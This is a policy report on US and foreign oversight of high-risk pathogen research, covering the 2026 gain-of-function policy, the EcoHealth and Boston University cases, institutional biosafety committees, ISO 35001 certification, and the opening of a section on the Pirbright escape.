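Every federal life sciences award must include a clause in which the recipient confirms that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. The clause refers to the False Claims Act, a civil law against obtaining federal money by deceit. Courts can order a violator to pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Whistleblowers can bring cases themselves and keep a share of the money recovered, which gives laboratory staff a reason to report false attestations that auditors haven't seen.

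A false statement breaches the Act only if it is material, meaning it could influence payment. The clause makes materiality easier to prove, though the Supreme Court held in 2016 that such a label does not prove it by itself. The government must also show that the person knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, so an honest scientific misjudgement should not lead to liability.

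A researcher could lose her grant and be barred from new ones over an honest misjudgement, because these penalties also cover a failure "to recognize and report" dangerous gain-of-function research that nobody had anticipated. The main Canadian offence, by contrast, applies only to people who acted knowingly. The American agency may also treat a researcher's violation as her institution's.

Five years without federal life sciences money would be ruinous for a research university. The threat will make universities careful, perhaps so careful that they drop acceptable projects. Officials may also hesitate to use a penalty that would harm thousands of people who had no part in the violation.

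### The review body and the guidance

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the panel. One passage gives them 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions, but another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, uses the 120-day date. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page listed neither a panel nor guidance, and the projects that NIH had flagged as potential dangerous gain-of-function research were still on hold. Even if the agencies meet the November date, some of these projects will have been idle for about 17 months.

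The policy requires the guidance to define roles, responsibilities and review standards, and gives the White House the final say on every agency's plans. The panel writes its own charter and criteria. Its members will include officials and outside experts, in fields ranging from microbiology and ethics to law enforcement, and intelligence agencies will be able to contribute information. Because the funding agencies set up the panel, it is more independent of applicants than of funders. A Senate bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would instead create a separate board within the executive branch.

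### EcoHealth Alliance and the limits of monitoring

The policy relies on grant holders to report their own problems, and one earlier grant shows how that can go wrong. In 2014 NIH awarded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, a five-year grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, so NIH had no agreement with the laboratory that did some of the riskiest work.

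The project included building hybrid viruses from a known bat virus and parts of newly discovered ones. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the funding pause applied, and accepted EcoHealth's argument that it did not. They added a condition requiring EcoHealth to stop the experiments and tell NIH immediately if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the virus it came from.

In a later experiment, mice infected with one hybrid became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. NIH told Congress in October 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in its April 2018 progress report and that NIH had raised no concern at the time. If so, NIH already had the warning in its files. EcoHealth's next report was due in September 2019 but arrived in August 2021. The viruses were only distant relatives of the one that causes COVID-19,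 so the case is evidence about monitoring and has little bearing on how the pandemic began.

In January 2023 the health department's inspector general published an audit of three NIH awards to EcoHealth, worth about $8 million in total. The auditors concluded that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively. NIH did not follow up promptly on EcoHealth's overdue report, and so missed chances to examine the research more closely. EcoHealth could not obtain the laboratory records that NIH wanted from Wuhan. The auditors also found that EcoHealth had spent about $89,000 in ways the grant rules did not allow.

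Sanctions came in the wrong order. NIH ended the coronavirus grant in April 2020, amid political pressure over the Wuhan connection, but the inspector general found the termination improper. NIH restored the grant that summer, immediately suspended it, and let a reduced version restart in 2023. In September 2023 the health department barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years. It suspended EcoHealth in May 2024, and in January 2025 it barred the non-profit and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. The January 2025 bans came more than five years after EcoHealth missed its reporting deadline and long after the experiments had finished.

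The July 2026 policy bars federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, so it would prevent a repeat in China, assuming China is on that list. Elsewhere, the head of the funding agency must ensure that a foreign institution meets American biosafety and biosecurity standards. But the policy gives funders no new right to enter a foreign partner's laboratory or read its notebooks. The 24-hour rule, like EcoHealth's growth condition, works only if the grant holder reports the problem and somebody at the agency reads the report.

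### Research the government does not pay for

Executive Order 14292 also told the White House science office to develop a strategy for research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered. The new policy, issued fourteen months later, left the question to an interagency working group. Its footnote on the need for legislation implies that the executive branch cannot fully oversee this research on its own. The policy applies very differently to three groups.

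| Who pays, and where | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| A federal agency | Attestation, review where needed, and a ban on dangerous gain-of-function research |
| A private funder, at an institution that also receives federal life sciences money | The institution must identify potential or actual dangerous gain-of-function research and report it to its main federal funder each year; no ban |
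| A private funder, at an institution with no federal money | Nothing; the government "strongly encouraged" equivalent oversight |

Under the rule for the middle group, a university can't hide a risky project from its federal funder by finding a private donor, and the government will learn how much of this research exists. The public may learn less, because agencies will treat the reports as proprietary business information where appropriate.

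The only pressure on the last group is a warning that failure to adopt similar oversight may affect future eligibility for federal money. This might persuade a young biotechnology company that hopes for a government contract, but it means little to a company with committed private investors or to anyone with malicious intent.

The policy also largely excludes computational work. A scientist may use software to design a new form of a biological agent, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create the agent. The science office will convene a group to monitor advances in the overlap between biology and AI. As Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) pointed out, this is well short of a ban on using AI in hazardous biological projects.

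NIH proposes to widen its ordinary safety rules in the same way. Its draft policy (NIH, 2026) would replace its guidelines on genetic engineering and also cover unmodified agents that cause human disease. Institutions would give a written assurance of compliance, which would need NIH's approval and be valid for four years. The policy would remain a term of award and apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

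### Objections from scientists, and the replies

The most common complaint, which began with the executive order, is that the definitions are vague. In May 2025, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts thought the order's wording could curtail studies with little risk and high potential benefits. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on this research, cautiously supported the order. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, he said agencies could implement the 2026 policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

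The bird flu proposal shows why. If the virologist sets out to produce resistant mutants, she is seeking a listed outcome, but if she tests the drug and watches for resistance, her work may count only as potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which the panel can approve. The lab work could be almost identical in both cases. The policy defines "has the potential" as a likelihood that relevant experts would consider non-trivial, but it does not define the "substantial risk" that puts research in the prohibited category. A footnote asks reviewers to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm, but does not explain how this fits with a flat prohibition.

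In its summary, the U.S. government defends the new policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. One policy is easier to find than several, but whether it is clearer depends on the guidance. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against risky experiments, makes a better case for broad wording in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He welcomes case-by-case oversight of the grey areas because no list can cover everything biologists will do. Canada's licensing law rests on similar reasoning, but its regulator also publishes an assessment method, and American applicants do not yet have an equivalent.

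*A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a RAND working paper, recommends that agencies adopt a transparent decision-making framework with defined, objective criteria that either experts or AI systems could apply. The criteria would help with the bird flu proposal if they distinguished between the two versions of the experiment. Someone would still have to use judgement to estimate how likely a mutant is to spread.

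Other scientists object to the prohibition itself. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make it harder for the country to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argued that ending the funding "undermines our primary defense" (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, Infection Control Today, 2026).

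Defenders reply that the policy does not prohibit essential medical products or countermeasures, and that it does not restrict most basic and applied research. That offers less reassurance to a scientist whose work might lead to a vaccine in ten years than to one who already has a product in development. Objectors can't easily show which discoveries a ban would prevent. Their most concrete evidence of harm may turn out to be the projects that NIH paused in 2025, some of which the panel might find harmless.

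Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asked in the same magazine what specific gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. The funding agencies will choose them, which is an uncomfortable answer. As for the gap, the 2017 framework produced three reviews in about five years, all on referral from the funder. A panel that can examine attestations nobody has referred would address that failure. EcoHealth's overdue report also went almost two years without reaching NIH. To address that, NIH would need enough staff to read progress reports and notice when one has not arrived.

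## How well do institutions review their own pathogen research?

When an American university engineers a pathogen with NIH money, its institutional biosafety committee (IBC), made up mostly of university employees, approves the experiment. Federal officials do not individually review most of these experiments. NIH issued the first version of the rules in 1976, and its *Implementation Update* (2025) puts the number of committees in the thousands.

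The current NIH *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* (2024) require a biosafety committee to have at least five members who together can judge the safety of genetic engineering. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment, as local health officials or doctors might. An institution that engineers organisms at BSL-3 or BSL-4 must also give its biological safety officer a seat. NIH recommends but does not require a seat for laboratory technicians, who do much of the handling.

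Once an institution takes NIH money for genetic engineering, the Guidelines apply to all its genetic engineering, whoever pays for it. If the institution breaks them, NIH can withdraw the money or require NIH approval before any further genetic engineering project.

Members must stand aside when the committee reviews a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in, but they may review a project run by a friend or their head of department. The rule also cannot remove the institution's own interest in keeping the grant.

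### What the committee decides alone

NIH sorts experiments by how much outside approval they need.

| Experiment | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe resistance to an important drug, if it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally | The NIH director, after at least 15 days of public comment, and the committee |
| Cloning genes for the most potent toxins | NIH staff and the committee |
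| Putting engineered genetic material into human volunteers | The committee, alongside any other regulators involved |
| Engineering pathogens in risk groups 2 to 4 | The committee, before work starts |
| Low-risk engineering, for instance with harmless bacteria | The committee, but the scientist may start on the day of notifying it |
| Exempt work, including much routine work with standard laboratory strains | Nobody |

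The fourth row matters most for pathogen research. Under the Guidelines, a committee can approve adding a gene to a group 4 virus without consulting NIH, although the law on listed agents may involve other officials. The committee also sets the containment level for many animal experiments and may relax the usual level in some cases. NIH concedes that risk assessment is "ultimately a subjective process", so two competent committees could reasonably assess the same experiment differently.

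The Guidelines leave two large gaps. They cover only genetic engineering, so a scientist may grow an unmodified group 3 pathogen without asking the committee, unless the university requires it. The review they prescribe covers containment, facilities, procedures and training, but not whether the experiment is worth the risk or whether somebody could misuse the results.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft replacement for the Guidelines that would close the first gap. To limit the extra work, the draft would let a single committee member approve research on unmodified group 2 organisms. Approvals would lapse after three years. The committee would keep its two outside members. Members with any conflict of interest, financial or not, would have to stand aside but would still count towards a quorum. NIH is taking comments until 19 October 2026. According to NIH's *Biosafety Modernization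 Initiative* (2026), the final version is due in the autumn and would take effect six months later.

### What the minutes reveal

For decades, outsiders who wanted to know how a committee worked had to request its minutes, which the Guidelines require institutions to provide. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, requested minutes from several hundred American institutions. It reported that many could not produce proper minutes and that some committees seldom or never met. The group wanted tighter controls and its findings are more than twenty years old, but an institution that cannot produce minutes has broken the Guidelines, whatever the requester's motives.

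NIH tightened the rule in March 2025, announcing that it would publish the names of all committee members. Institutions must also post approved minutes on a public website for every meeting from 1 June 2025, though they may redact some material. Anyone can now compare committees without writing to them, and the differences are large.

The University of Florida's *2025 Meeting Minutes* page has minutes for 14 meetings between June and December, two a month. MTSU's *IBC Meeting Minutes* page lists three meetings at Middle Tennessee State University between September 2025 and March 2026. James Madison University (2025) schedules a meeting only when a scientist submits a proposal. The University of Louisiana at Lafayette has posted an undated notice that it has approved no minutes since the rule began. Portland State University's *Meeting Minutes* page reports no meetings so far in 2026, but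 also has a link labelled as the minutes for July 2026.

A committee that rarely meets may have little to review. Some universities do almost no work with pathogens, and much routine genetic engineering is exempt. But under the Guidelines, committees must also re-examine approved research periodically, and a committee that waits for new proposals could easily neglect that duty. Minutes can't establish whether it has, because they don't show what staff do between meetings.

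Some institutions hire a company to run their biosafety committee, often because they are taking part in a gene therapy trial. One such company, WCG, had been posting its clients' minutes on its own site, but NIH told it that this did not satisfy the rule on posting minutes. In January 2026, more than seven months after the rule took effect, WCG's *Posting of IBC Meeting Minutes on an Institutional Website* (2026) asked clients to supply a web address of their own and acknowledged that many might need time. Some of those institutions were presumably still out of compliance.

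Published minutes also let outsiders see conflicts of interest. In Texas A&M University-San Antonio's *IBC Meeting Minutes* (2025), the chair declares that the protocol under discussion is the chair's own. This may have been proper, since the work fell outside the NIH Guidelines and the chair disclosed the conflict, but it shows how hard it is for a small institution to find reviewers who are not also applicants. The same minutes list seven attendees but eight votes to adjourn, a discrepancy an auditor would want explained, though someone may have arrived late.

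These pages are a handful out of thousands, and they leave out institutions that haven't posted one. Nobody appears to have published a full count of the institutions that comply. NIH could produce one fairly easily because it already holds a register of committees, and WCG adds the web address for each client's minutes to that register.

Posted minutes also seldom appear in time for neighbours to object to a particular project. Committees post minutes only after approving them, typically at the next meeting, so a committee that meets quarterly may publish its reasons three months after the experiment began. Neighbours can still use the minutes to judge the committee's habits.

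### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

Boston University's committee was among the more open by the standards of the Guidelines. It had posted minutes online years before NIH required it. The university's *March 2021 IBC Meeting Minutes* (2021) list 13 members and eight guests by name. Its *September 2024 IBC Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that members of the public attended and heard the director of the university's high-containment laboratories describe current and planned research.

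In October 2022, researchers at Boston University's National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories (NEIDL) posted a study of a hybrid virus that combined parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. They wanted to learn why the Omicron variant caused milder disease. Newspapers reported that they had created a deadly new strain. The university's *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* called the coverage false and cited approvals from its own committee, which includes local residents as well as scientists, and from the Boston Public Health Commission, the city's health agency. Few American cities have an agency that approves such research, so the project had more local review than most.

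The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that had funded some of the team's work, did not know about the hybrid. In an interview with the health news site STAT, excerpted in Slashdot's *Boston University Researchers' Testing of Lab-Made Version of COVID-19 Draws Government Scrutiny*, NIAID official Emily Erbelding said the agency wished the team had told it beforehand.

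The disagreement was partly about funding, since the university held that it did not have to tell an agency that had not paid for the experiment. The laboratories' director admitted that the guidelines were unclear, calling it "a murky world" (Offord, *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*). NIH later asked the university how it had cited its funding. Boston University's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories* stressed that the query had nothing to do with safety and promised researchers clearer advice on acknowledging grants.

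The dispute was also about which strain to compare the hybrid with. The university chose the original 2020 strain, which was deadlier in mice than the hybrid. David Ho, a Columbia University virologist who thought the research valuable, worried that the hybrid could evade many antibodies and was more harmful than the Omicron then circulating. Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?* reported his view and said it was unclear whether the study had broken any rule. The 2017 framework covered enhanced pathogens, and a hybrid can be enhanced relative to one parent strain but weakened relative to the other.

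The failure in this case was that two local bodies could approve an experiment of national interest and neither had to make sure that the federal government knew. The evidence that the biosafety committee failed, as critics sometimes claim, is thin. Its job was to decide whether the laboratory could contain the virus, the work took place at BSL-3, and nobody reported an exposure or escape. The reporting duty in the July 2026 policy could now cover such a project, though the university's own appointees would still decide whether it qualified.

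### Committees with a regulator behind them, and committees without

British laboratories that engineer microorganisms must also consult a committee, but there the law requires it and the committee only advises. The employer remains responsible for the risk assessment. The Health and Safety Executive can inspect the laboratory and challenge the assessment, and the two most hazardous classes of work need its consent.

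British law does not reserve committee seats for local people, so the American committee is formally more open to its neighbours. But a British university that underestimates the danger of an experiment has a reasonable chance of being told so by someone with no stake in the grant. This check is weakest for class 1 work, which should carry little or no risk and needs no individual notification once the regulator knows about the premises. If a committee wrongly endorses a class 1 rating, only an inspection is likely to reveal the mistake.

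Canada's version is looser, because an applicant with a poor oversight plan can still get a licence. Requiring self-review by law therefore helps only to the extent that officials examine institutions' decisions.

In 2014 the German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, asked universities and institutes to set up ethics committees for security-relevant research. These committees consider whether someone could misuse the knowledge or products of a project, in any discipline from virology to computer science. Scientists bring cases to the committees, which give non-binding opinions. No law requires an institution to have such a committee.

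Germany's voluntary ethics committees supplement its biosafety law, which regulates genetic engineering and requires permits for work with dangerous pathogens, so a virologist who ignored her committee would still need a permit. The weakness is that scientists who see no potential for misuse in their work do not have to consult a committee. In 2014 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, proposed a law requiring scientists to consult a national commission before the most worrying research, but it was not enacted. Supporters of the voluntary model reply that it teaches researchers to recognise hazards that no list would include, and that the German constitution protects freedom of research. Both points have force, but neither solves the problem of researchers who do not want advice.

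### The arguments for self-review

The best argument for letting institutions review their own research is local knowledge. A biosafety officer knows things that a reviewer in Washington can't learn from a form, such as which laboratory has an unreliable cabinet and which research group has just lost its most experienced technician. Gillum and Vogel (2026), in *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, report that biosafety professionals see outside reviewers as relying on standardised reports and checklists that miss how people work. The white paper draws on surveys, interviews and a two-day meeting of practitioners at Arizona State University.

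In *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy* (Issues in Science and Technology), David Gillum, who has worked in biosafety for more than thirty years, describes how a routine experiment on *E. coli* can unexpectedly change the bacterium in a way associated with greater virulence. The proposal for such an experiment would pass a checklist review, so somebody at the bench has to notice the change, understand it and know whom to tell.

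The record is mixed on defenders' further claim that institutional review is fast. Florida's committee could consider a proposal within about two weeks. At Middle Tennessee State, a scientist who missed the December meeting could wait up to twelve weeks for the next one listed. The Canadian regulator's average of 17 business days for a group 2 licence falls between the two. Institutional review can be quick at a busy university, but at a small one it may be no faster than review by a government office.

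Another argument for letting institutions review their own research is that they should feel responsible for the experiments they approve, and their own staff are the people most likely to fall ill from them. NIH takes this view, describing "motivation and good judgment" as essential to safety because no set of rules can foresee every experiment. This is a sensible view of how laboratories work, but it is hard to test.

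### The arguments against

The objection to institutional review is that committee members judge their colleagues' work on behalf of an employer that wants the grant. The institution also appoints the outside members, and insiders can outvote them. Thirteen members voted at Boston University's September 2024 meeting. On a committee of that size, the two outside members that NIH requires would be a small minority.

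Much of the evidence for this objection comes from biosafety professionals. Participants in the Arizona meeting described settings where raising a concern could damage relationships or reduce their influence, so people softened, delayed or withheld warnings. Gillum and Vogel add that institutions reward research output, funding and reputation, while a biosafety programme succeeds when nothing happens. They recommend giving biosafety staff the authority to halt work and enough independence from the institution's other interests, which suggests that not all committees and officers already have these.

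These accounts come from a small group with a professional interest in having more authority. The white paper does not measure how often committees approved something they should have refused, and no one has shown that laboratories with active committees have fewer accidents. But biosafety staff had little reason to invent a reluctance to speak up, since it reflects badly on their profession, and the posted minutes independently confirm that committees differ greatly in how much they do.

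The evidence therefore supports local review as a way of assessing risk, but much less as the only check. Officials in Ottawa or Washington could not assess thousands of routine experiments as knowledgeably as people who work beside them. The case against self-review is strongest where the institution has most to lose from a refusal. There, the British arrangement looks better than the American one because a regulator can reject the local committee's advice.

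Under NIH's draft policy, the agency would decide the containment level for newly discovered or newly designed pathogens that have no established classification. The draft also lists reviewing reports of serious incidents among NIH's responsibilities, but not routine visits to check whether a laboratory is doing what its committee approved.

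## Can certification to a safety standard replace regulation?

Certification brings an outside auditor into the laboratory, which NIH's draft policy would not routinely do. Few laboratories are certified to ISO 35001, the main standard for pathogen work, and no government appears to accept certification in place of its own inspections. The best evidence on whether certification prevents accidents therefore comes from ordinary workplaces.

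### What the standard requires

ISO's *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2019) applies to any organisation that works with, stores, transports or disposes of hazardous biological materials, except laboratories that test food or animal feed. It covers both accidents and theft.

If a hospital laboratory that grows tuberculosis bacteria wants to comply, its top managers must first adopt a policy, provide enough money and staff, and assign responsibilities. The standard provides for a biorisk management committee and an adviser whose role resembles that of the Canadian safety officer. The laboratory then identifies its hazards, assesses the risks, chooses precautions and sets objectives, such as retraining everyone who uses a safety cabinet by June. It keeps an inventory, looks after workers' health and rehearses emergencies. Its own staff or consultants audit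 the system periodically, and managers review the results. If an audit finds a freezer of cultures unlocked, the laboratory must lock it, find out why it was unlocked and prevent a recurrence. Managers call this cycle Plan-Do-Check-Act.

Each laboratory sets its own objectives and criteria for acceptable risk. The same standard can therefore apply to a small clinic and a vaccine factory, but two certified laboratories may tolerate quite different risks. A certificate is stronger evidence that a laboratory manages risk systematically than that the risk is low.

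Slides from CDC (2024), the US public health agency, describe a self-assessment that turns the standard into 184 yes-or-no questions. Only 38 concern operations, the part that includes protective clothing, waste and the inventory. The rest cover areas such as leadership, planning, training and auditing. The laboratory calculates a percentage for each part, so a missing inventory could lower its score no more than missing meeting minutes would.

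### From a workshop agreement to ISO 35001

The standard began as CWA 15793, an agreement that a workshop of interested parties drew up in 2008 under the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). The revised edition, CEN's *Laboratory biorisk management* (2011), carries a disclaimer on its cover that it is not an official CEN standard and that CEN's national members are not accountable for its technical content.

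The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 35001 in November 2019, using the same principles. According to CDC's *ISO 35001 Standard Published*, its lead author was Ren Salerno, who directed the agency's laboratory systems division. Government scientists therefore helped write a standard that American law does not require anyone to follow.

The text has barely changed since. A 2024 amendment dealt with climate action. In January 2026 the organisation published 139 pages of guidance, which add no requirements. According to ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, work on a new edition began on 20 March 2026 and should finish by November 2028.

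### Who issues the certificate, and who can take it away

ISO's *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* (2026) defines certification as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems, or persons". An ISO 35001 certificate covers a system, the way an organisation manages biological risk. Other credentials cover individuals. For example, NSF, an American standards body, accredits technicians who test biosafety cabinets. Even if a laboratory hires an excellent technician, its managers can ignore the test results.

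| | Who grants it | What it establishes | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A government | The holder may do specified work | The work is illegal |
| Certificate for an organisation | A certification company or similar body | Its management system meets a standard | The work may continue, unless a customer or funder objects |
| Certificate for a person | A professional or technical body | The individual is competent at a task | The person may lose work, depending on the employer |

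The laboratory normally chooses its auditor and pays the fee. In two certificates to other management standards, the certifier's power to withdraw the certificate comes from a private contract. *Management System Certificate* (2025), from the certification company DNV, covers a Danish maker of diagnostic tests. It lasts three years and may become invalid if the maker breaks its agreement with DNV. A workplace-safety certificate from SGS, another certification company, remains valid only if the client passes follow-up audits.

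The Danish company had obtained its first certificate from a different certifier. Companies change auditors for ordinary reasons, such as price, but every auditor knows that a client who dislikes a strict report can leave. The main restraint on leniency is accreditation, in which a national body checks that certifiers are competent and impartial. A certifier that approved everybody could lose its accreditation and most of its customers. But the accreditor does not repeat every audit.

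An auditor can have better incentives than this. According to Merck Animal Health's *Cologne Site certification* (2012), a German statutory accident insurer audited a foot-and-mouth research and vaccine site in Cologne in March 2012, and the site became one of the first in the world certified to CWA 15793. An insurer that pays for workers' injuries has a financial reason to find faults. But foot-and-mouth virus rarely infects people, so farmers rather than the insurer would have borne most of the cost of an escape.

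### Few certificates, and no substitute for inspection

Nobody appears to have published a count of laboratories certified to ISO 35001. Morris (2024) reported in *Worth the risk?*, an article in a New Zealand safety journal, that few high-containment laboratories anywhere had sought certification and that none in New Zealand had. Her source was a specialist, who also told her that Indonesia was the only country with ISO 35001 on its list of certifiable standards. A New Zealand laboratory could hire a foreign auditor, but New Zealand authorities would not recognise the certificate.

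The Institut Pasteur du Cambodge's BSL-3 laboratory holds a certificate from MUTU International, an Indonesian company that sells audits. Even in Indonesia, many laboratories would struggle to qualify. Morris cites a study that checked 11 Indonesian university laboratories against 202 items from the standard. They scored lowest on performance evaluation, mainly because most had never audited themselves.

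Indonesia and Singapore have both adopted ISO 35001 as a national standard. Adoption makes the standard official but does not by itself oblige laboratories to follow it. Canada inspects laboratories against its own biosafety standard, and New Zealand's agriculture ministry uses national facility standards.

American laboratories have mostly used ISO 35001 without seeking certificates. *Building Biorisk Management Across Public Health Laboratories* (Marsico, 2026) describes a project run by the Association of Public Health Laboratories with CDC, in which advisers visit a laboratory, list the gaps between its practice and the standard, and help close them. Four laboratories have completed the pilot and two more are joining this year. Marsico says the work has helped them identify and reduce risks, but gives no accident figures. The College of American Pathologists has relayed CDC's offer of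 access to the standard, but does not assess laboratories against it for accreditation.

Cost and a shortage of recognised auditors explain part of the slow uptake. Morris mentions that certification requires investment in buildings and commitment from senior managers. A laboratory that already faces government inspection also gains little from certification unless a customer or partner asks for it.

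### Does certification reduce accidents?

No study appears to have compared accidents at certified and uncertified pathogen laboratories. In *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity*, written for Arb Research, Hadshar (2023) was 90% confident that the evidence for biological standards in general is poor. One specialist told her that the field was close to "flying ~blind" because nobody collected data on incidents per laboratory-year.

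The closest substitute for evidence on ISO 35001 is research on OHSAS 18001, a workplace-safety standard that the British Standards Institution published in 1999. Its successor, ISO 45001, has the same basic structure as ISO 35001, so the research covers a similar kind of management system, although the hazards are very different.

The main difficulty is measuring the effect of certification itself. If careful companies are more likely to seek certificates, certified workplaces will have fewer injuries even if certification achieves nothing. Certification can also look less effective than it is, because companies in dangerous industries face more pressure to get certified.

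*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government injury data for individual American workplaces. Workplaces that sought certificates already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so the study matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. Certification reduced injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by an estimated 24%.

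That is a large effect for a management standard, and the method is much better than a simple comparison. But it cannot rule out every other change that happens at the same time as certification. For example, a company might appoint a determined safety director who seeks a certificate and cuts injuries in the same year, but who would have cut them without the auditor. According to Bureau Veritas, itself a certifier, the certification industry's association supplied the certificate data. The injury data came from the government, so this does not discredit the result, but an independent replication would help.

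Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found that safety improved after certification at 211 listed American manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning a fault in one step quickly affects the next. This is mildly encouraging for high-containment laboratories, which depend on air handling, waste treatment and human procedures working together.

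The Spanish evidence is less favourable. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a national survey of 5,147 companies, of which 1,898 reported holding a certificate.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Fatal accidents were the only outcome with a statistically significant difference, and companies without certificates did better. After the researchers adjusted for industry and size, certified companies had slightly fewer minor accidents. Certificates were more common in accident-prone industries. In construction, 45% of companies had one, compared with 29% in public administration and education.

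The figures on deaths do not show that certification causes deaths. Deaths are rare, most of the gap came from mining and manufacturing, and a survey taken at one time cannot show what happened after each company got its certificate. Some managers may also have misunderstood the survey question, since a third of farming and fishing companies reported holding a certificate, which seems high for a voluntary standard. The researchers did check answers against other records where they could.

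The American and Spanish results are compatible if companies in dangerous industries seek certificates more often and, within each industry, the safer companies get them. I put more weight on the American estimate because it follows workplaces over time. But Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues point out that some companies adopt a standard only on paper, to improve their image. The American estimate doesn't rule this out, since an average reduction of 20% could include many companies where nothing changed.

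The implications for pathogen research are less clear. Better training and supervision should reduce the procedural errors behind most recorded laboratory infections. But an escape that starts an outbreak is a different kind of event, and the fact that certification reduces minor injuries does not show that it makes such an escape less likely. A 20% fall in laboratory infections would also be very hard to detect because most countries do not count them.

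### What a standard can add, and what needs a law

Standards are most useful where the state has few inspectors. Hadshar thought it 80% likely that voluntary standards spread between countries more easily than regulation, because each legislature has to write its own law. A poor country might take ten years to build a competent inspectorate, but a laboratory there could hire an outside auditor much sooner. An independent audit would also give foreign partners, such as an American funding agency, some information about a laboratory they cannot easily visit, though little about the particular experiment.

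The difficulty is finding an auditor whom others trust. According to Morris, the *Global BioLabs Report 2023* proposed that an existing international group of biosafety regulators could audit laboratories against ISO 35001. National regulators could also do the audits, but foreign scientists might not trust a certificate from a government with a poor reputation. Auditors from several countries would be more credible, but they would need funding.

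A standard can also fill gaps in a statute. New Zealand's laboratory inspectors focus on keeping organisms inside the building, and its workplace-safety regulator had issued no guidance on biological risk in laboratories when Morris wrote. In 2023 newspapers reported two typhoid infections among the country's laboratory workers. In one case the contributing factors included misuse of safety cabinets and inconsistent use of gloves, which regular internal audits should catch. A hospital and a regulator that both use the standard also share a vocabulary, so they can compare their findings.

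A voluntary standard could delay a law, because opponents of a law can cite the laboratories that follow the standard as a reason not to regulate the rest. Hadshar notes that critics and supporters alike saw NIH's genetic engineering guidelines as a way to prevent legislation, and half a century later the United States still has no general law on such work.

The main problem with voluntary certification is that the laboratory that most needs an audit may be the least likely to ask for one. A company with no government funding and no demanding customers loses nothing by refusing. The public also learns little from a certificate, which shows the holder, the scope and the dates, while the auditor's findings normally go to the client.

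Governments can agree to other terms for outside experts. The World Health Assembly asked WHO to inspect the two laboratories that hold the world's remaining smallpox virus, one in the United States and one in Russia, every two years. Independent specialists inspect them using international standards, and WHO publishes their reports after removing sensitive details. The latest inspection of the American laboratory ended on 1 May 2026. After an earlier inspection, WHO (2017) gave CDC, which runs that laboratory, 30 days to produce a plan to address the problems found, but left CDC responsible for the laboratory's safety.

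Even this arrangement depends on the laboratory's cooperation when something is badly wrong. Suppose an auditor finds that the exhaust filter in a BSL-3 laboratory has failed. She can refuse the certificate and tell the managers to stop work, but if they carry on, she can only call somebody with legal powers.

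## Does it matter if the regulator also funds or runs laboratories?

In 2007, Britain's agriculture ministry, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), held the legal powers over laboratories at the country's main foot-and-mouth site, which it licensed and inspected. It was also the biggest customer of the research institute there. That made Defra a promotional regulator, meaning one that funds, runs, buys from or has a duty to advance the activity it regulates. When virus escaped that summer and infected cattle, ministers commissioned two reviews that had to consider whether this arrangement had contributed.

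### The escape from Pirbright

Three organisations shared the site at Pirbright in Surrey. The Institute for Animal Health, which was largely publicly funded, studied and diagnosed livestock diseases. Merial, a private company, made vaccines. Stabilitech, a small firm, used a laboratory inside the institute. A public research council owned the land, sponsored the institute and was Merial's landlord.

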